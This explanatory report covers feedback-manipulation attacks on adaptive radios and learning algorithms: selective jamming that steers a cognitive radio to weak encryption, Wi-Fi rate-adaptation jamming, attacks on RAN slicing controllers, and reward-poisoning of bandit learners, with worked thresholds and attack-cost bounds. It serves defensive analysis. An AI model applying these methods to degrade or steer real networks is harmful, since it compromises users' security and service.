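# Offline and online optimisation in adaptive systems: protection against manipulated feedback

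## Adaptive systems and two ways to tune them

An adaptive system changes its own settings to suit the conditions in which it works. For example, a Wi-Fi adapter lowers its transmission rate as a laptop moves away from the router. To find good settings, such a system can try them and keep whatever works best, or it can measure its surroundings and calculate which settings should work best. The two methods differ in speed, resource use and accuracy. They also differ in security, because someone who can distort the results of trials can influence which settings the system chooses. Clancy and Goergen (2008) argued in *Security in Cognitive Radio Networks* that radios which measure once and then calculate are immune to that kind of interference.

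*Application of Artificial Intelligence to Wireless Communications* (2007), a Virginia Tech dissertation, defines a cognitive radio as a wireless device that senses its environment and decides how to use the available radio resources to reach a certain quality of service. The cognitive radio is a good running example because it has few settings and its goals can be written in one line of algebra.

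### What the radio chooses, and how it keeps score

A *configuration* is the set of values that a system can choose for itself. Clancy and Goergen list eight settings for a radio: centre frequency, bandwidth, power, modulation type, coding rate, channel access protocol, encryption type and frame size. Two are enough here. Modulation is the way a radio encodes bits onto a radio wave; a faster modulation packs more bits into each symbol but generally fails more often on a poor channel. The security level is the strength of the encryption. The radio's *environment* is everything outside it that affects how well a configuration performs: distance, background noise, other transmitters, and any attacker within range.

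To compare configurations the radio needs an *objective function*, a formula that turns a configuration and its results into one score to be maximised. Clancy and Goergen use a weighted sum of three goals:

$$f = w_1P + w_2R + w_3S$$

*P* scores low power consumption, so a radio that draws less power has a higher *P*. *R* scores the data rate, and *S* scores security. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ express how much each goal matters for the radio's task. For example, rate can have little weight in a radio that carries text messages, but not in one that carries video.

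The weights affect which settings the search chooses. In *Cognitive Radios with Genetic Algorithms*, Rondeau, Le and colleagues (2004) tested this on commercial radios, with a second radio interfering on an overlapping channel. When they weighted low error rate and low power about equally, the search chose a transmit power of 7 dBm, and the link still lost many packets. With the same interferer, they then put all the weight on low error rate. The search chose 17 dBm, ten times the power and the most the hardware allowed, and packet losses fell sharply.

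*Feedback* is the measured result of running a particular configuration, and in the three-goal formula it enters at only one place. The settings themselves fix *P* and *S*: a radio that selects strong encryption knows its security score before it has sent a single bit. *R* depends on how much data gets through, so the radio has to measure it, and anything that disturbs the channel disturbs the measurement. Suppose the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the transmit power stays constant, and the channel is clean enough for the fast modulation. Some invented but convenient numbers then give:

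| Modulation | Security level | P | R | S | Score f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Weak | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| Slow | Strong | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Fast | Weak | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Fast | Strong | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.79 |

Fast modulation with strong encryption has the highest score. If interference cuts *R* by 0.2 in a row, that row's score drops by 0.1 whether the interference comes from a neighbour's equipment or from someone with a jammer, because the formula has no term for the cause.

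### Tuning by trial

*Online optimisation* fills in that table by experiment. The radio transmits with a candidate configuration, measures the result and computes *f*. It keeps the candidate if the score beats the best so far and discards it otherwise, then tries another. Starting from slow and weak (0.44), it might try fast and weak (0.64, keep), then fast and strong (0.79, keep), then slow and strong (0.59, discard). The algorithms Clancy and Goergen have in mind, such as hill climbing and genetic algorithms, differ mainly in how they pick the next candidate. Hill climbing makes small changes to the current best, while a genetic algorithm recombines parts of several good candidates.

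For example, Minstrel, the Linux kernel's default algorithm for selecting Wi-Fi rates, sends most packets at the rate that has recently done best and some at other rates to see whether conditions have changed. *IteRate* (2026), a study of automatically written rate-control programs, puts this exploratory share at 10% of traffic.

In the mathematical literature this is a *bandit problem*, in which the chooser repeatedly picks among options and can learn their average rewards only by trying them. The usual measure of failure is *regret*, the reward lost by not always choosing the best option. *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Tuning-Free Link Adaptation* (2020) treats the choice of modulation in a mobile network as a bandit problem, with the receiver's acknowledgements as the only feedback.

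Trial results go out of date because of *drift*, which is change in the environment over time that makes an earlier choice worse. Chiavassa, Scanzio and Cena (2025), in *Wi-Fi Rate Adaptation for Moving Equipment in Industrial Environments*, simulated a device that sent one short message every half second while it moved back and forth in front of its access point. At one centimetre per second, Minstrel did about as well as it did for a stationary device. At one metre per second, the average delay at the longer distances rose to as much as 400 microseconds, because Minstrel was choosing rates based on results from places the device had already left.

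Tuning by trial is very attractive because it needs no theory of the channel. A measured *R* includes the effects of everything that touched the transmission, even things no engineer thought to model, which also makes trial worth attacking.

### Tuning by calculation

The other method fills in the table with predictions instead of trying each candidate. The radio measures its environment, uses a model to predict how each candidate would perform there, and adopts the one with the best predicted score. The prediction and comparison together are called the *offline search*. A system that does this and keeps the result until it next measures its environment is called an *observe-once system*.

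Newman, Barker and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive Engine Implementation for Wireless Multicarrier Transceivers*, worked out the middle step in detail. Their radio senses the noise on its channel and builds an internal model from it. Textbook formulas then predict the error rate of any combination of power and modulation. For the simplest modulation they use

$$\text{error rate} = Q\left(\sqrt{\frac{\text{transmit power}}{\text{noise power}}}\right)$$

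where *Q(x)* is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds *x*. If the signal has nine times the power of the noise, the formula predicts about 1.3 wrong bits in a thousand. If it has four times the power, the figure is about 23 in a thousand. The radio gets both numbers from one noise measurement and some arithmetic, and it transmits nothing at either power level to find them out.

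Newman and colleagues simulated a radio with 64 parallel subcarriers and about 500 combinations of power and modulation for each. That was too many to check exhaustively, so they searched the model with a genetic algorithm. An online system might use the same family of algorithm, because whether a search is offline depends only on where its scores come from. The researchers' goals were low power, few errors and high throughput, with weights that add up to 1. A "low power" weighting, with 0.80 on power, produced an average of 0.02 milliwatts per subcarrier, against a maximum of about 2.5. An "emergency" weighting, with 0.80 on avoiding errors, produced slow modulations at roughly 40% of full power.

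In the running example, an observe-once radio measures the noise, calculates that *R* should be 0.8 for the fast modulation and 0.4 for the slow one, and picks the bottom row, as the online radio did. The only difference is how the two radios obtain the *R* column. The online radio measured each row while running that row's configuration, whereas the observe-once radio calculated every row from one observation. That calculation makes sense only if what the system observes does not depend on its configuration. This report calls that condition the *independence assumption*, after the term "independence" used by Clancy and Goergen, who base the claim of immunity on it.

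Real equipment often mixes the methods. In a 5G network, the phone reports the quality of its channel, and an inner loop at the base station converts the report into an estimate of signal strength relative to interference and noise (Peri, Russo and colleagues, 2024, *Offline Reinforcement Learning and Sequence Modeling for Downlink Link Adaptation*). The base station then chooses the fastest setting whose pre-computed error rate stays within a target, as *SALAD* (2025) describes. These steps rely on calculation, but an outer loop corrects the estimate by trial. It lowers the estimate by a fixed step whenever a packet fails and raises it by a smaller step whenever one succeeds. With a target of 10% failures, nine successes cancel one failure. The result of using one setting therefore affects the next choice.

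### Policy radios and learning radios

Clancy and Goergen sort radios by their internal parts. Every cognitive radio in their scheme has a knowledge base, which holds the current settings and sensor readings, and a reasoning engine, which applies rules to it. The rules specify which actions are available, under which conditions, and how each would change the radio's state. The engine searches for the combination of actions that scores best. A *policy radio* has only these two parts. The earlier article *Applications of Machine Learning to Cognitive Radio Networks* (Clancy, Hecker and colleagues, 2007) describes such radios as "hard-coded with a list of rules". A *learning radio* adds a learning engine, which can start with no rules, try configurations, and store the results for later decisions.

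False sensor data can push a policy radio into a bad choice only for the current round of observing and acting, but a learning radio may retain what it learned from the false data after they stop. Clancy and Goergen call the first kind of interference sensory manipulation and the second belief manipulation. *Security of Spectrum Learning in Cognitive Radios* (Bahrak and Park, 2013) later applied the second term to radios that learn which channels are worth checking, where an attacker can contaminate the stored past results.

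Some policy radios respond to the results of their own configurations, so not all of them are observe-once systems. Clancy and Goergen come close to equating the two when they remark that a radio which observes once and searches offline needs no learning engine in theory, since fixed rules could reproduce its behaviour. But in one of their own examples, an attacker jams a policy radio whenever it switches to a faster modulation, which holds it at low speed for as long as the jamming lasts. The absence of a learning engine limits how long the damage lasts, because the radio stores no lessons, but it does not prevent trial results from affecting which configuration the radio chooses.

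### Two meanings of "offline"

Clancy and Goergen call the observe-once method "offline learning", but the term now means something else in machine learning. Offline reinforcement learning is learning how to act from a fixed dataset without further interaction with the environment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it in nearly those words. The dataset is a log in which each entry records a state, the action that some system took in it, the state that followed and the reward (*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, 2026).

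The log is a record of trials. Peri and colleagues used such a log, from an industrial simulator, to train offline learners to choose modulation settings. A controller trained by reinforcement learning had first run the simulated network and recorded which of 28 settings it used in each situation and how efficiently each transmission then used the spectrum. The offline learners matched online ones when that controller had gathered suitable data. They made no live trials during training, so a working network would not suffer from their bad guesses. But if somebody had jammed the network whenever the first controller used a certain setting, the log would record poor performance for that setting. A learner would then learn that the setting performs badly, even if it trained months later on a computer with no antenna.

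The observe-once radio has no such log. It takes a description of the environment as input and uses a model to predict the result of a configuration. "Offline search" here therefore means using a model to choose a configuration without running the candidates live. It does not include training on records of what happened when someone else ran them.

### Four questions about the attacker

Whether either method is safe depends on what the attacker can do, including whether they can see which configuration is running. Network security distinguishes off-path attackers, who can inject data but cannot watch the traffic in real time, from on-path attackers, who can do both. The on-path position is hard to reach in a wired network, but anyone within range of a radio network has it, and Clancy and Goergen conclude that wireless designers must assume attackers do. An attacker who can recognise the current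 configuration can interfere with some configurations and leave others alone, which is called *configuration-dependent manipulation*. Without this ability, a jammer lowers every row of the table without favouring any.

In the running example, the attacker cannot alter *P* or *S*, because they follow from the radio's own settings. It can reduce the measured *R* by jamming the channel. When it does this to make the system prefer a configuration of the attacker's choosing, the attack is *feedback manipulation*. The attacker can also cause a *false observation*, a distorted measurement of the environment that is the same whatever configuration is running. For instance, it can imitate a television signal so that the radio mistakes a free channel for an occupied one. Encryption does not help against either attack, because the sensors measure raw radio energy, which carries no signature to check.

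The *attack cost* is the total amount by which an attacker changes rewards or data. A jammer has a limited power supply, and Clancy and Goergen point out that designers can sometimes use such limits to calculate an upper bound on the harm. To make strong encryption look worse than weak encryption, the jammer has to reduce $w_2R$ by more than the stronger encryption adds to $w_3S$, so the change it needs to make also depends on the weights.

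A learning radio is most vulnerable to an attacker while it is learning. Clancy and Goergen describe a radio that shares a channel with a licensed user who transmits at regular intervals. The radio learns this rhythm so that it can transmit in the gaps. If an attacker makes the pattern look random during the learning phase, the radio cannot predict the gaps, even after the attacker has gone. An observe-once radio is exposed for much less time, only while it takes its measurement, but an attacker present then can distort the one observation on which every predicted score depends.

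## How an attacker steers a system through its feedback

An attacker can make a radio use weak encryption without access to its software. Clancy and Goergen describe doing this by jamming the channel whenever the radio tries strong encryption and leaving it clear otherwise. The radio measures a poor data rate whenever strong encryption is on, so weak encryption scores better and the radio settles on it. They call this an *objective function attack*, although the attacker changes only one of the function's inputs and not the function itself.

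The trick also works on people. Clancy and Goergen imagine an engineer setting up a wireless link between two networks. If the link fails every time the engineer enables encryption, the engineer may eventually blame the encryption and run the link without it.

### How much jamming it takes

Let $s_1$ be the security score of the weaker encryption and $s_2$ the score of the stronger one. On a clean channel the radio measures the rate $r_2$ with either. The attacker's jamming lowers the rate to $r_1$, but only while the radio is using the stronger encryption. The radio then prefers the weaker encryption if

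$$w_1P + w_2r_2 + w_3s_1 > w_1P + w_2r_1 + w_3s_2$$

The left side is the score for weak encryption on a clean channel, and the right side is the score for strong encryption on a jammed one. The power terms are the same and cancel. Solving for $r_1$ gives

$$r_1 < r_2 - \frac{w_3}{w_2}(s_2 - s_1)$$

The ratio $w_3/w_2$ is the amount of data rate that the radio will trade for one unit of security. Multiplying it by $s_2 - s_1$ gives the most data rate that the radio would give up for the stronger encryption, so the attacker has to take away more than that.

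With the weights and scores of the running example, the threshold for the fast modulation is 0.8 − (0.3 ÷ 0.5) × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.5. Suppose the attacker jams the fast, strong configuration until *R* is 0.45. Its total score falls from 0.79 to 0.615, below the 0.64 for fast modulation with weak encryption. The attacker can ignore slow modulation with strong encryption, which scores only 0.59 on a clean channel. So the attacker only has to interfere with one of the four configurations, and *R* for that configuration stays above half its normal value.

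The attacker has to recognise that configuration when it appears, which is easy for some settings. Noubir, Rajaraman and colleagues point out in *On the Robustness of IEEE802.11 Rate Adaptation Algorithms against Smart Jamming* that every Wi-Fi packet includes its transmission rate in a header that any receiver in range can read. Clancy and Goergen add that an attacker could use the same method to make a radio avoid particular frequencies, bandwidths or modulations. Their inequality covers the simplest case, where one measurement determines each score. Theorems on attack cost extend the calculation to learners that average many noisy results.

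### When the weights protect the radio

With weights of 0.1 for power, 0.3 for rate and 0.6 for security, the threshold becomes 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.2. A data rate cannot be negative, so no amount of jamming will make this radio choose weak encryption. Fast modulation with strong encryption scores 0.60 even if the attacker blocks every packet, while the version with weak encryption scores 0.54 on a clean channel. In general, the radio is safe from this attack if $w_3(s_2 - s_1)$ is at least $w_2r_2$, which the designer can check before the radio transmits.

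A radio's purpose therefore affects how easily an attacker can steer it. A video radio puts a high weight on rate, so it is easier to steer than a radio that carries text messages.

However, these weights protect only the choice of encryption, and the attacker has still cut the link. The radio that scores 0.60 under total jamming delivers no data, but its objective function ranks that outcome above a working link with weak encryption.

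The protection also depends on how the radio searches. Suppose the encryption levels run from 0.4 to 0.9 at intervals of 0.1, and the radio uses hill climbing, which moves in small steps. With the security-heavy weights, the first step, from 0.4 to 0.5, adds 0.06 to the score. The attacker can cancel that gain by cutting *R* by slightly more than 0.2, which is possible when *R* starts at 0.8. The radio then rejects the step and never tries 0.9. The same weights would have protected it if it had compared the weakest and strongest levels directly.

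### Why the preference can outlast the jamming

Suppose the attacker leaves once the radio has settled on weak encryption. The radio has a stored score of 0.615 for fast modulation with strong encryption, and it keeps measuring 0.64 for its current configuration. Those new measurements are accurate, but they don't show how strong encryption would perform on the clean channel. The radio can correct the stored score only by trying strong encryption again.

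One clean trial may not be enough to correct the radio's estimate. Suppose the radio averages all its results for each configuration, and the attacker has completely blocked ten trials of strong encryption, each of which scored 0.39. The radio then needs 17 clean trials, at 0.79 each, to raise the average above 0.64. If it uses 10% of its transmissions for exploration and divides them equally among the three configurations it is not using, those 17 trials take about 510 transmissions. If it has stopped exploring, it will use weak encryption indefinitely. This is why Clancy and Goergen recommend that learned beliefs should expire.

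Wi-Fi equipment shows the same effect, but in its transmission rate rather than its encryption. In 2011 Noubir and colleagues connected a sender, a receiver and a jammer by cable and tested the algorithms that real Wi-Fi cards used to choose their rates. By jamming only 5 to 8 packets a second, they could hold a link at 1 megabit per second. Against SampleRate, then the default algorithm in a popular Linux driver, eight short pulses a second did as much damage as jamming at regular intervals with 100 times the energy.

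The attack requires little interference because the algorithm stays at a slow rate as long as its own record favours that rate. SampleRate explores much as Minstrel does, by trying a different rate after every ten packets. Once the link is slow, the attacker can leave the ordinary packets alone and spoil only these occasional trials.

Recovery was also much slower than the initial fall. For example, the ONOE algorithm lowers its rate after one second in which packets need, on average, at least one retry. To raise it again, ONOE usually has to build up ten credits, gaining one for each second in which more than 90% of packets get through and losing one for every other second. In a busy network, it may never reach ten. With three stations competing for the channel, about 10% of transmissions collide even without an attacker, and Noubir and colleagues calculated that ONOE's chance of raising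 its rate was then below 0.1%. ONOE could therefore stay at the lowest rate after the jamming stopped, because ordinary collisions kept it from gaining enough credits.

An earlier experiment helps separate this learned harm from the direct harm of jamming. In *A measurement driven, 802.11 anti-jamming system*, Pelechrinis, Broustis and colleagues (2009) tested 80 Wi-Fi links against a jammer that alternated between one to five seconds on and one to eight seconds off. They compared automatic rate selection with a fixed rate. While the jammer was on, the links they plotted delivered almost nothing with either method, which is direct harm. When it switched off, a link with a fixed rate could use the whole quiet period. A link with automatic selection lost much of that period solely because of what its algorithm had learned: it had to climb back up through the slower rates, and the jammer often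 returned before it had finished.

The learned loss was largest on fast links, which have to climb the furthest to reach their best rate. With a similar jammer, a fixed rate of 54 megabits per second beat SampleRate on any link that delivered more than about 15% of its packets. A fixed rate of 6 megabits per second beat it only on links that delivered more than 82%.

This jammer interfered with all configurations alike, but it still misled the algorithms because they treated each lost packet as evidence that the current rate was too fast. Uniform jamming can therefore favour slow configurations when a system has a built-in assumption about why failures occur, although it favours none when the system simply compares scores.

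An attacker who jams rarely is also harder to detect. Bahrak and Park modelled a detector that counts failed transmissions until it has enough evidence to decide whether somebody is jamming. If a free channel stays free 90% of the time, their formula implies that the detector needs about 17 times as many observations to catch an attacker who jams a tenth of the time as one who jams half the time. They also argue that the usual defences limit jamming's immediate effect but not its long-term effect on a learning radio. In *Defense Against Objective Function Attacks in Cognitive Radio Networks*, Pei, Li and Ma (2011) proposed checking the radio's parameters for tampering and reported that this worked in simulation.

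### Teaching a radio to interfere

So far the misled radio has harmed only its own users. Clancy and Goergen describe a second attack, on a radio that shares a channel with a licensed user, in which the radio learns to disrupt somebody else's transmissions. They call it a *malicious behaviour attack*. The radio is supposed to transmit only when the licensed user is silent, and its objective function rewards throughput *T* and penalises interference *I*:

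$$f = w_TT - w_II$$

The attacker jams the channel whenever the licensed user is silent and stops when the licensed user starts transmitting. It uses a signal that the radio's sensors do not pick up, so the channel still appears to be free. The radio gets poor results at the times when it ought to transmit and better ones when it ought to wait. With invented values, and weights of 0.7 for throughput and 0.3 for interference, the scores are:

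| What the radio does | T | I | Score f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmits while the channel is free, no jamming | 0.8 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Transmits while the channel is free, jammed | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Transmits over the licensed user | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| Stays silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the attacker, the radio would transmit when the channel is free. Under attack, it gets the best available score by transmitting over the licensed user, so it effectively becomes a jammer.

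The formula shows that this attack needs favourable conditions, although Clancy and Goergen present it as fairly easy. The throughput the radio gains by transmitting over the licensed user has to outweigh the penalty for interference. With weights of 0.5 each, that row of the table scores −0.1, and the radio would do better to stay silent. The radio's own signal also has to get through while the licensed user is transmitting, which will not always happen. The attack fails against any radio with a fixed rule that forbids transmission when its sensors detect a licensed user, because such a radio never runs the trial from which it would learn the wrong behaviour.

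Experiments on Wi-Fi equipment confirm that a misled radio can harm its neighbours. Noubir and colleagues jammed one link in a network until its rate setting dropped from 54 megabits per second to 1, and its average throughput fell from 16.1 to 1.02. The other links kept their rate setting of 54, yet their throughput fell from 15.4 to 0.96. Wi-Fi gives each station an equal chance to send a packet, and a packet sent at the lowest rate occupies the channel for far longer, so the other stations had to wait for the slow one to finish.

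Clancy and Goergen go further and suggest that bad behaviour could spread like a virus. Each radio is part of the environment its neighbours learn from. If what one radio learns makes it transmit in a way that teaches the next radio the same behaviour, the attacker needs to mislead only the first. Clancy and Goergen give no working example and claim only that such a chain is "not entirely implausible".

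### Video quality and sending rates

An attacker can also corrupt feedback without jamming. Some systems rely on their users to report the results of trials, and a user can lie. *(Self) Driving Under the Influence* (Meier, Holterbach and colleagues, 2019) describes how this could work against Pytheas, a system that tunes services such as video streaming.

Pytheas groups clients by features such as location and internet provider. It tries different options within a group, collects reports of how well the service performed, and makes its next decision for the whole group. An attacker who controls several clients in a group can falsely report poor quality. Pytheas may then lower the video quality for every client in the group, including those whose connections were working well.

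An attacker who controls part of the network path can slow the traffic to and from only one of the sites that deliver the video, which is closer to the objective function attack. Pytheas detects the site's poor performance and moves whole groups of clients to another site, which can overload it. In both cases, tampering with a small share of the traffic can have a large effect because each decision covers many clients.

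Meier and colleagues suggest looking at the spread of results within each group. If a few clients report low throughput and the rest report high throughput, Pytheas could handle those few separately. That should help as long as the attacker controls only a minority of the group. It would not undo any lasting effect on users. Meier and colleagues cite a Google finding that people who had experienced slow search results made fewer searches, even after the speed returned to normal.

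Their other example, PCC, is a protocol that controls how fast a computer sends data. It tries a rate slightly above the current one and a rate slightly below it, computes a score for each from the throughput and the packet losses, and moves toward the rate with the better score. An attacker on the path can drop packets during these trials so that both rates score about the same. PCC repeats the trials with larger differences, up to 5%, but neither rate scores clearly better, so its sending rate keeps swinging by 5% in each direction. If the attacker does this to many connections with the same destination, the combined swings make the traffic there hard to manage.

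Here the attacker only has to remove the difference on which PCC bases its decision, without making PCC prefer anything in particular. It also has to keep dropping packets, because PCC keeps running trials and would get a usable result from the first pair of trials without interference. The harm is therefore mostly direct. Meier and colleagues suggest that PCC could check whether its losses coincide with the higher or the lower trial rate, and could limit the size of its experiments. They describe the attacks on Pytheas and PCC but do not measure how well the attacks work.

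### Jamming a controller that keeps learning

Some newer experiments replace the simple search with reinforcement learning. A cellular base station divides its radio capacity into resource blocks and shares them among different kinds of service, called slices. *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) simulates a base station with 11 blocks, where a learning controller decides which slices to serve in each time slot. A slice for mobile broadband needs five blocks, a slice for urgent traffic that must arrive reliably needs three, and a slice for large numbers of simple connected devices needs one.

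The attacker can jam up to five blocks at a time. It has no access to the controller, but jamming can make transmissions fail, which lowers the controller's reward. The attacker is a learning system too. It earns a point for each failed request, which it detects from the short error messages that phones send back.

With a budget of five blocks, the attacker can jam either broadband alone or both smaller slices. Broadband has a request in 60% of time slots, and the smaller slices in 40% and 30%. Jamming the pair therefore causes an average of 0.7 failures per slot, against 0.6 for broadband. The attacker learned to target the pair, and both smaller slices suffered severe breaches of their service guarantees. Tashman and Cherkaoui describe the steady effect on broadband as minimal, although they report more breaches than usual in all three slices during the attack phase of their recovery test.

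The jamming directly caused much of the lost reward. The controller earns up to 1.3 points for serving all three slices and loses 2 points for each slice in breach of its guarantee. The urgent slice must have at least 95% of its requests served over the last 20 time slots, which contain about eight requests. A single jammed request therefore puts it in breach until that request is more than 20 slots old. When two slices are in breach, the controller loses 4 points per slot, even if it chooses its actions well.

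When the jamming stopped, broadband recovered fastest and the two smaller slices took longer. The reward eventually returned to the level of a controller that had never been attacked, so Tashman and Cherkaoui conclude that the attack did no permanent damage. Their set-up may make recovery easier than it would be in a crowded network, because the three slices need only nine of the base station's 11 blocks and the controller always has room to serve them all. False feedback can therefore make serving a jammed slice look pointless without making another slice look like a better use of the same blocks.

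The attack is based on an experiment that gives a numerical estimate of the learned harm. *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing* (Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2021) also simulated a base station with 11 blocks and an attacker who could jam up to five. The jamming lasted 10,000 time slots, or 2.3 seconds. The controller's normal reward was 3.032 per slot. Once the jamming stopped, the reward took 2,038 slots to return to normal after a learning attacker, 1,365 after a jammer that looked only for the greatest immediate damage, and 1,202 after one that chose its blocks at random.

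These times include a delay caused by averaging rather than by learning. Shi and colleagues measured the reward as an average over the previous 1,000 slots, so this average would have taken about 1,000 slots to recover even if the controller had returned to perfect decisions as soon as the jamming stopped.

The figures for lost reward need the same correction, which makes a bigger difference to them. At its lowest, the average reward was 2.714 below normal. Even if the controller had recovered instantly, that gap would have closed in a straight line over 1,000 slots, giving a total recorded loss of about 2.714 × 500 = 1,357. Shi and colleagues recorded a loss of 1,410 after the attack, which leaves only about 53 for bad decisions that the controller went on making. That is the normal reward from 17 slots, or about four milliseconds of service. This estimate is rough because it assumes that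 the reward was steady during the last 1,000 slots of jamming. The same calculation for the other two jammers leaves about 5 or less.

By comparison, a shortfall of about 2.7 throughout the attack would total about 27,000. Shi and colleagues present the lasting damage as a key advantage of their attack over ordinary jamming, but on these numbers nearly all the loss occurred while the jammer was on.

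False lessons could also have caused some of the loss during the attack, if they made the controller's decisions worse than they would have been without learning. In one defence that Shi and colleagues tested, the controller stops updating itself when its average reward drops by 10%, so it can learn very little from the jamming. This shortened the recovery when the attacker could jam three or more blocks. But the defences that reduced the lost reward in most cases were those that made the controller's choices more random, alone or in combination with others. The randomness makes it harder for the attacker to predict which blocks to jam, which reduces the direct harm.

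Learning during an attack can even be useful. The jammer that aimed only for immediate damage followed a fixed pattern, and the controller learned to work around it, so the controller's reward rose during the jamming. A controller that had stopped updating would not have improved.

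## What it costs to mislead a learning algorithm

When a learner averages many noisy results, the attacker has to tamper with the result every time the learner tries the option the attacker wants it to avoid. The amount of tampering needed therefore depends on how often the learner retries options that look poor.

Theorists study this as a bandit problem, in which a learner chooses one of *K* options in each of *T* rounds. Each option has a fixed average reward, and individual rewards vary randomly around it. For the radio, the options are configurations and the reward is the measured score *f*.

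In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) studied an attacker placed between a learner and its environment. In each round, the learner picks an option and the environment produces a reward. The attacker sees both and can change the reward by any amount before the learner receives it. The attacker wants the learner to choose one inferior option, the target, in nearly every round. They proved that, against two standard learners, an attacker can achieve this with changes whose total size grows only like log *T*, where *T* is the number of rounds.

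### Why the cost grows so slowly

Suppose first that the attacker knows every option's average reward. It leaves the target option's rewards unchanged. Whenever the learner picks another option, the attacker subtracts enough from the reward to put that option's average slightly below the target's. In the rewards the learner sees, the target then has the highest average.

A good learner's regret grows only like log *T*. In the altered problem, each choice of a non-target option adds at least a fixed amount to that regret, so the learner can make only about log *T* such choices. The attacker alters results only in those rounds. A better learner therefore helps the attacker, because it abandons poor options sooner and leaves fewer results to alter.

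The algorithm UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", shows where the logarithm comes from. It gives each option a bonus for being little tried and picks the option with the highest total. Jun and colleagues use the version

$$\text{average reward} + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in a single result, *t* is the current round and *N* is the number of times the learner has tried the option. The bonus shrinks with each try and grows very slowly while the option waits, so UCB eventually returns to everything.

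In the running example, fast modulation scores 0.79 with strong encryption and 0.64 with weak. Suppose the noise $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the attacker subtracts 0.25 from every result with strong encryption. The average for strong encryption falls to 0.54, which is 0.10 below weak encryption. UCB then retries strong encryption only while the bonus exceeds 0.10, or while *N* is less than 9 ln *t*. Over a million transmissions that allows 124 tries, so the attacker subtracts 124 × 0.25 = 31 in total. The radio loses 0.15 on almost every transmission, or nearly 150,000 in total.

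The same calculation, which ignores random error in the averages, gives these totals for other amounts:

| Subtracted per try | Average score the radio sees | Tries in a million transmissions | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.59 | 497 | 99 |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 124 | 31 |
| 0.40 | 0.39 | 20 | 8 |

The largest cut costs least overall, because the radio soon stops trying an option that looks so bad. A cut of 0.40 is also the most a jammer can manage here, since it removes the whole data rate of 0.8 at a weight of 0.5. A billion transmissions instead of a million would raise each total by only half. (These costs are in points of score. They do not measure the jammer's energy.)

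The attacker could instead raise the target's rewards, but it would then have to alter the feedback whenever the learner chose the target, which is nearly every round if the attack works. Jamming can only lower scores, but that requires less manipulation.

### When the attacker has to estimate

Real attackers seldom know the averages, but they can subtract a fixed amount from every non-target result. Jun and colleagues showed that this works if and only if the amount exceeds the largest lead that any option has over the target. With the security-heavy weights, even total jamming removes less than strong encryption's lead, so the attack on the radio fails however long it continues.

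An attacker that can subtract any amount does not have to guess. In Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB, it watches the rewards and, after each non-target choice, subtracts whatever brings that option's recorded average below the target's by a chosen margin, plus an allowance for estimation error. They proved that UCB then tries each non-target option at most

$$2 + \frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\ln T$$

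times, where $\Delta_0$ is the margin. With two options, a margin of 0.1 and the radio's numbers, that is 126 tries in a million rounds. Their cost bound comes to about 56, and it holds with 95% probability. An attacker that starts out ignorant of the averages therefore pays at most 56, where the fully informed one paid 31.

The other learner they attacked, ε-greedy, usually picks the option with the best average so far, but sometimes picks at random, with a probability that falls in proportion to 1/*t*. The attacker cannot influence the random picks, but it can make the learner choose the target option in all the remaining rounds. In a simulation with two options, ε-greedy chose the inferior one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it. In a run of ten million rounds, UCB chose the inferior option in all but two rounds under attack and in 156 without it.

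These proofs assume that the attacker knows which algorithm it faces and how noisy the rewards are, and that the average rewards stay constant. They also set no limit on how much the attacker can change a single reward, and Jun and colleagues say that bounded rewards need a new analysis.

The logarithmic growth also depends on exploration fading over time, and Minstrel's does not fade. If a two-option ε-greedy radio picked at random 10% of the time forever, it would try strong encryption about 50,000 times in a million transmissions. The attacker would have to remove at least the lead of 0.15 each time, or about 7,500 in total. That is far more than 31 but still only about 5% of what the radio loses, so permanent exploration increases the manipulation needed without preventing the attack.

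### An attack on any good learner

Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, removed the need to know the learner's algorithm. Their attacker keeps its own average of each option's original rewards, before any alteration, and an error margin that shrinks as results accumulate. When the learner picks a non-target option *a*, the attacker subtracts the largest lead over the target that is still plausible:

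$$\hat\mu_a - \hat\mu_{\text{target}} + \beta(N_a) + \beta(N_{\text{target}})$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is an average of original rewards and $\beta(N)$ is the error margin after *N* results. If the sum is negative, the attacker does nothing. With the radio's noise, two options and a 5% allowance for error, the margin is 0.31 after one result and 0.05 after a hundred. The attacker would therefore subtract about 0.77 after seeing each option once and about 0.26 after seeing each a hundred times.

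With high probability the cut is never smaller than the true lead, so the target always looks best on average. Liu and Shroff proved that any learner whose regret grows like log *T* will then choose the target in nearly every round, and that the attack cost also grows like log *T*. In their tests over 100,000 rounds, the attack had a slightly higher cost than Jun and colleagues' specialised attack when the learner was ε-greedy, and a much higher cost when it was UCB.

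Liu and Shroff call this the first result to show that no "robust and good" bandit algorithm can survive such attacks, where "good" means having low regret when nobody attacks. Suppose one radio works in a place where strong encryption itself ruins the data rate, and another works where a jammer produces the same results. If the radios learn only from rewards, they have no way to distinguish the two places. A learner that reliably settles on weak encryption in the first place must therefore do so in the second.

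The claim does not cover learners that accept higher regret, learners with another source of information about the channel, or attackers who cannot subtract as much as the true lead. The proof also has a weakness, because the learner's guarantee normally applies to rewards with fixed averages, whereas this attacker subtracts less as its estimates improve. A learner that checks whether an option's results have changed over time might notice this change.

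### The cheapest possible attack

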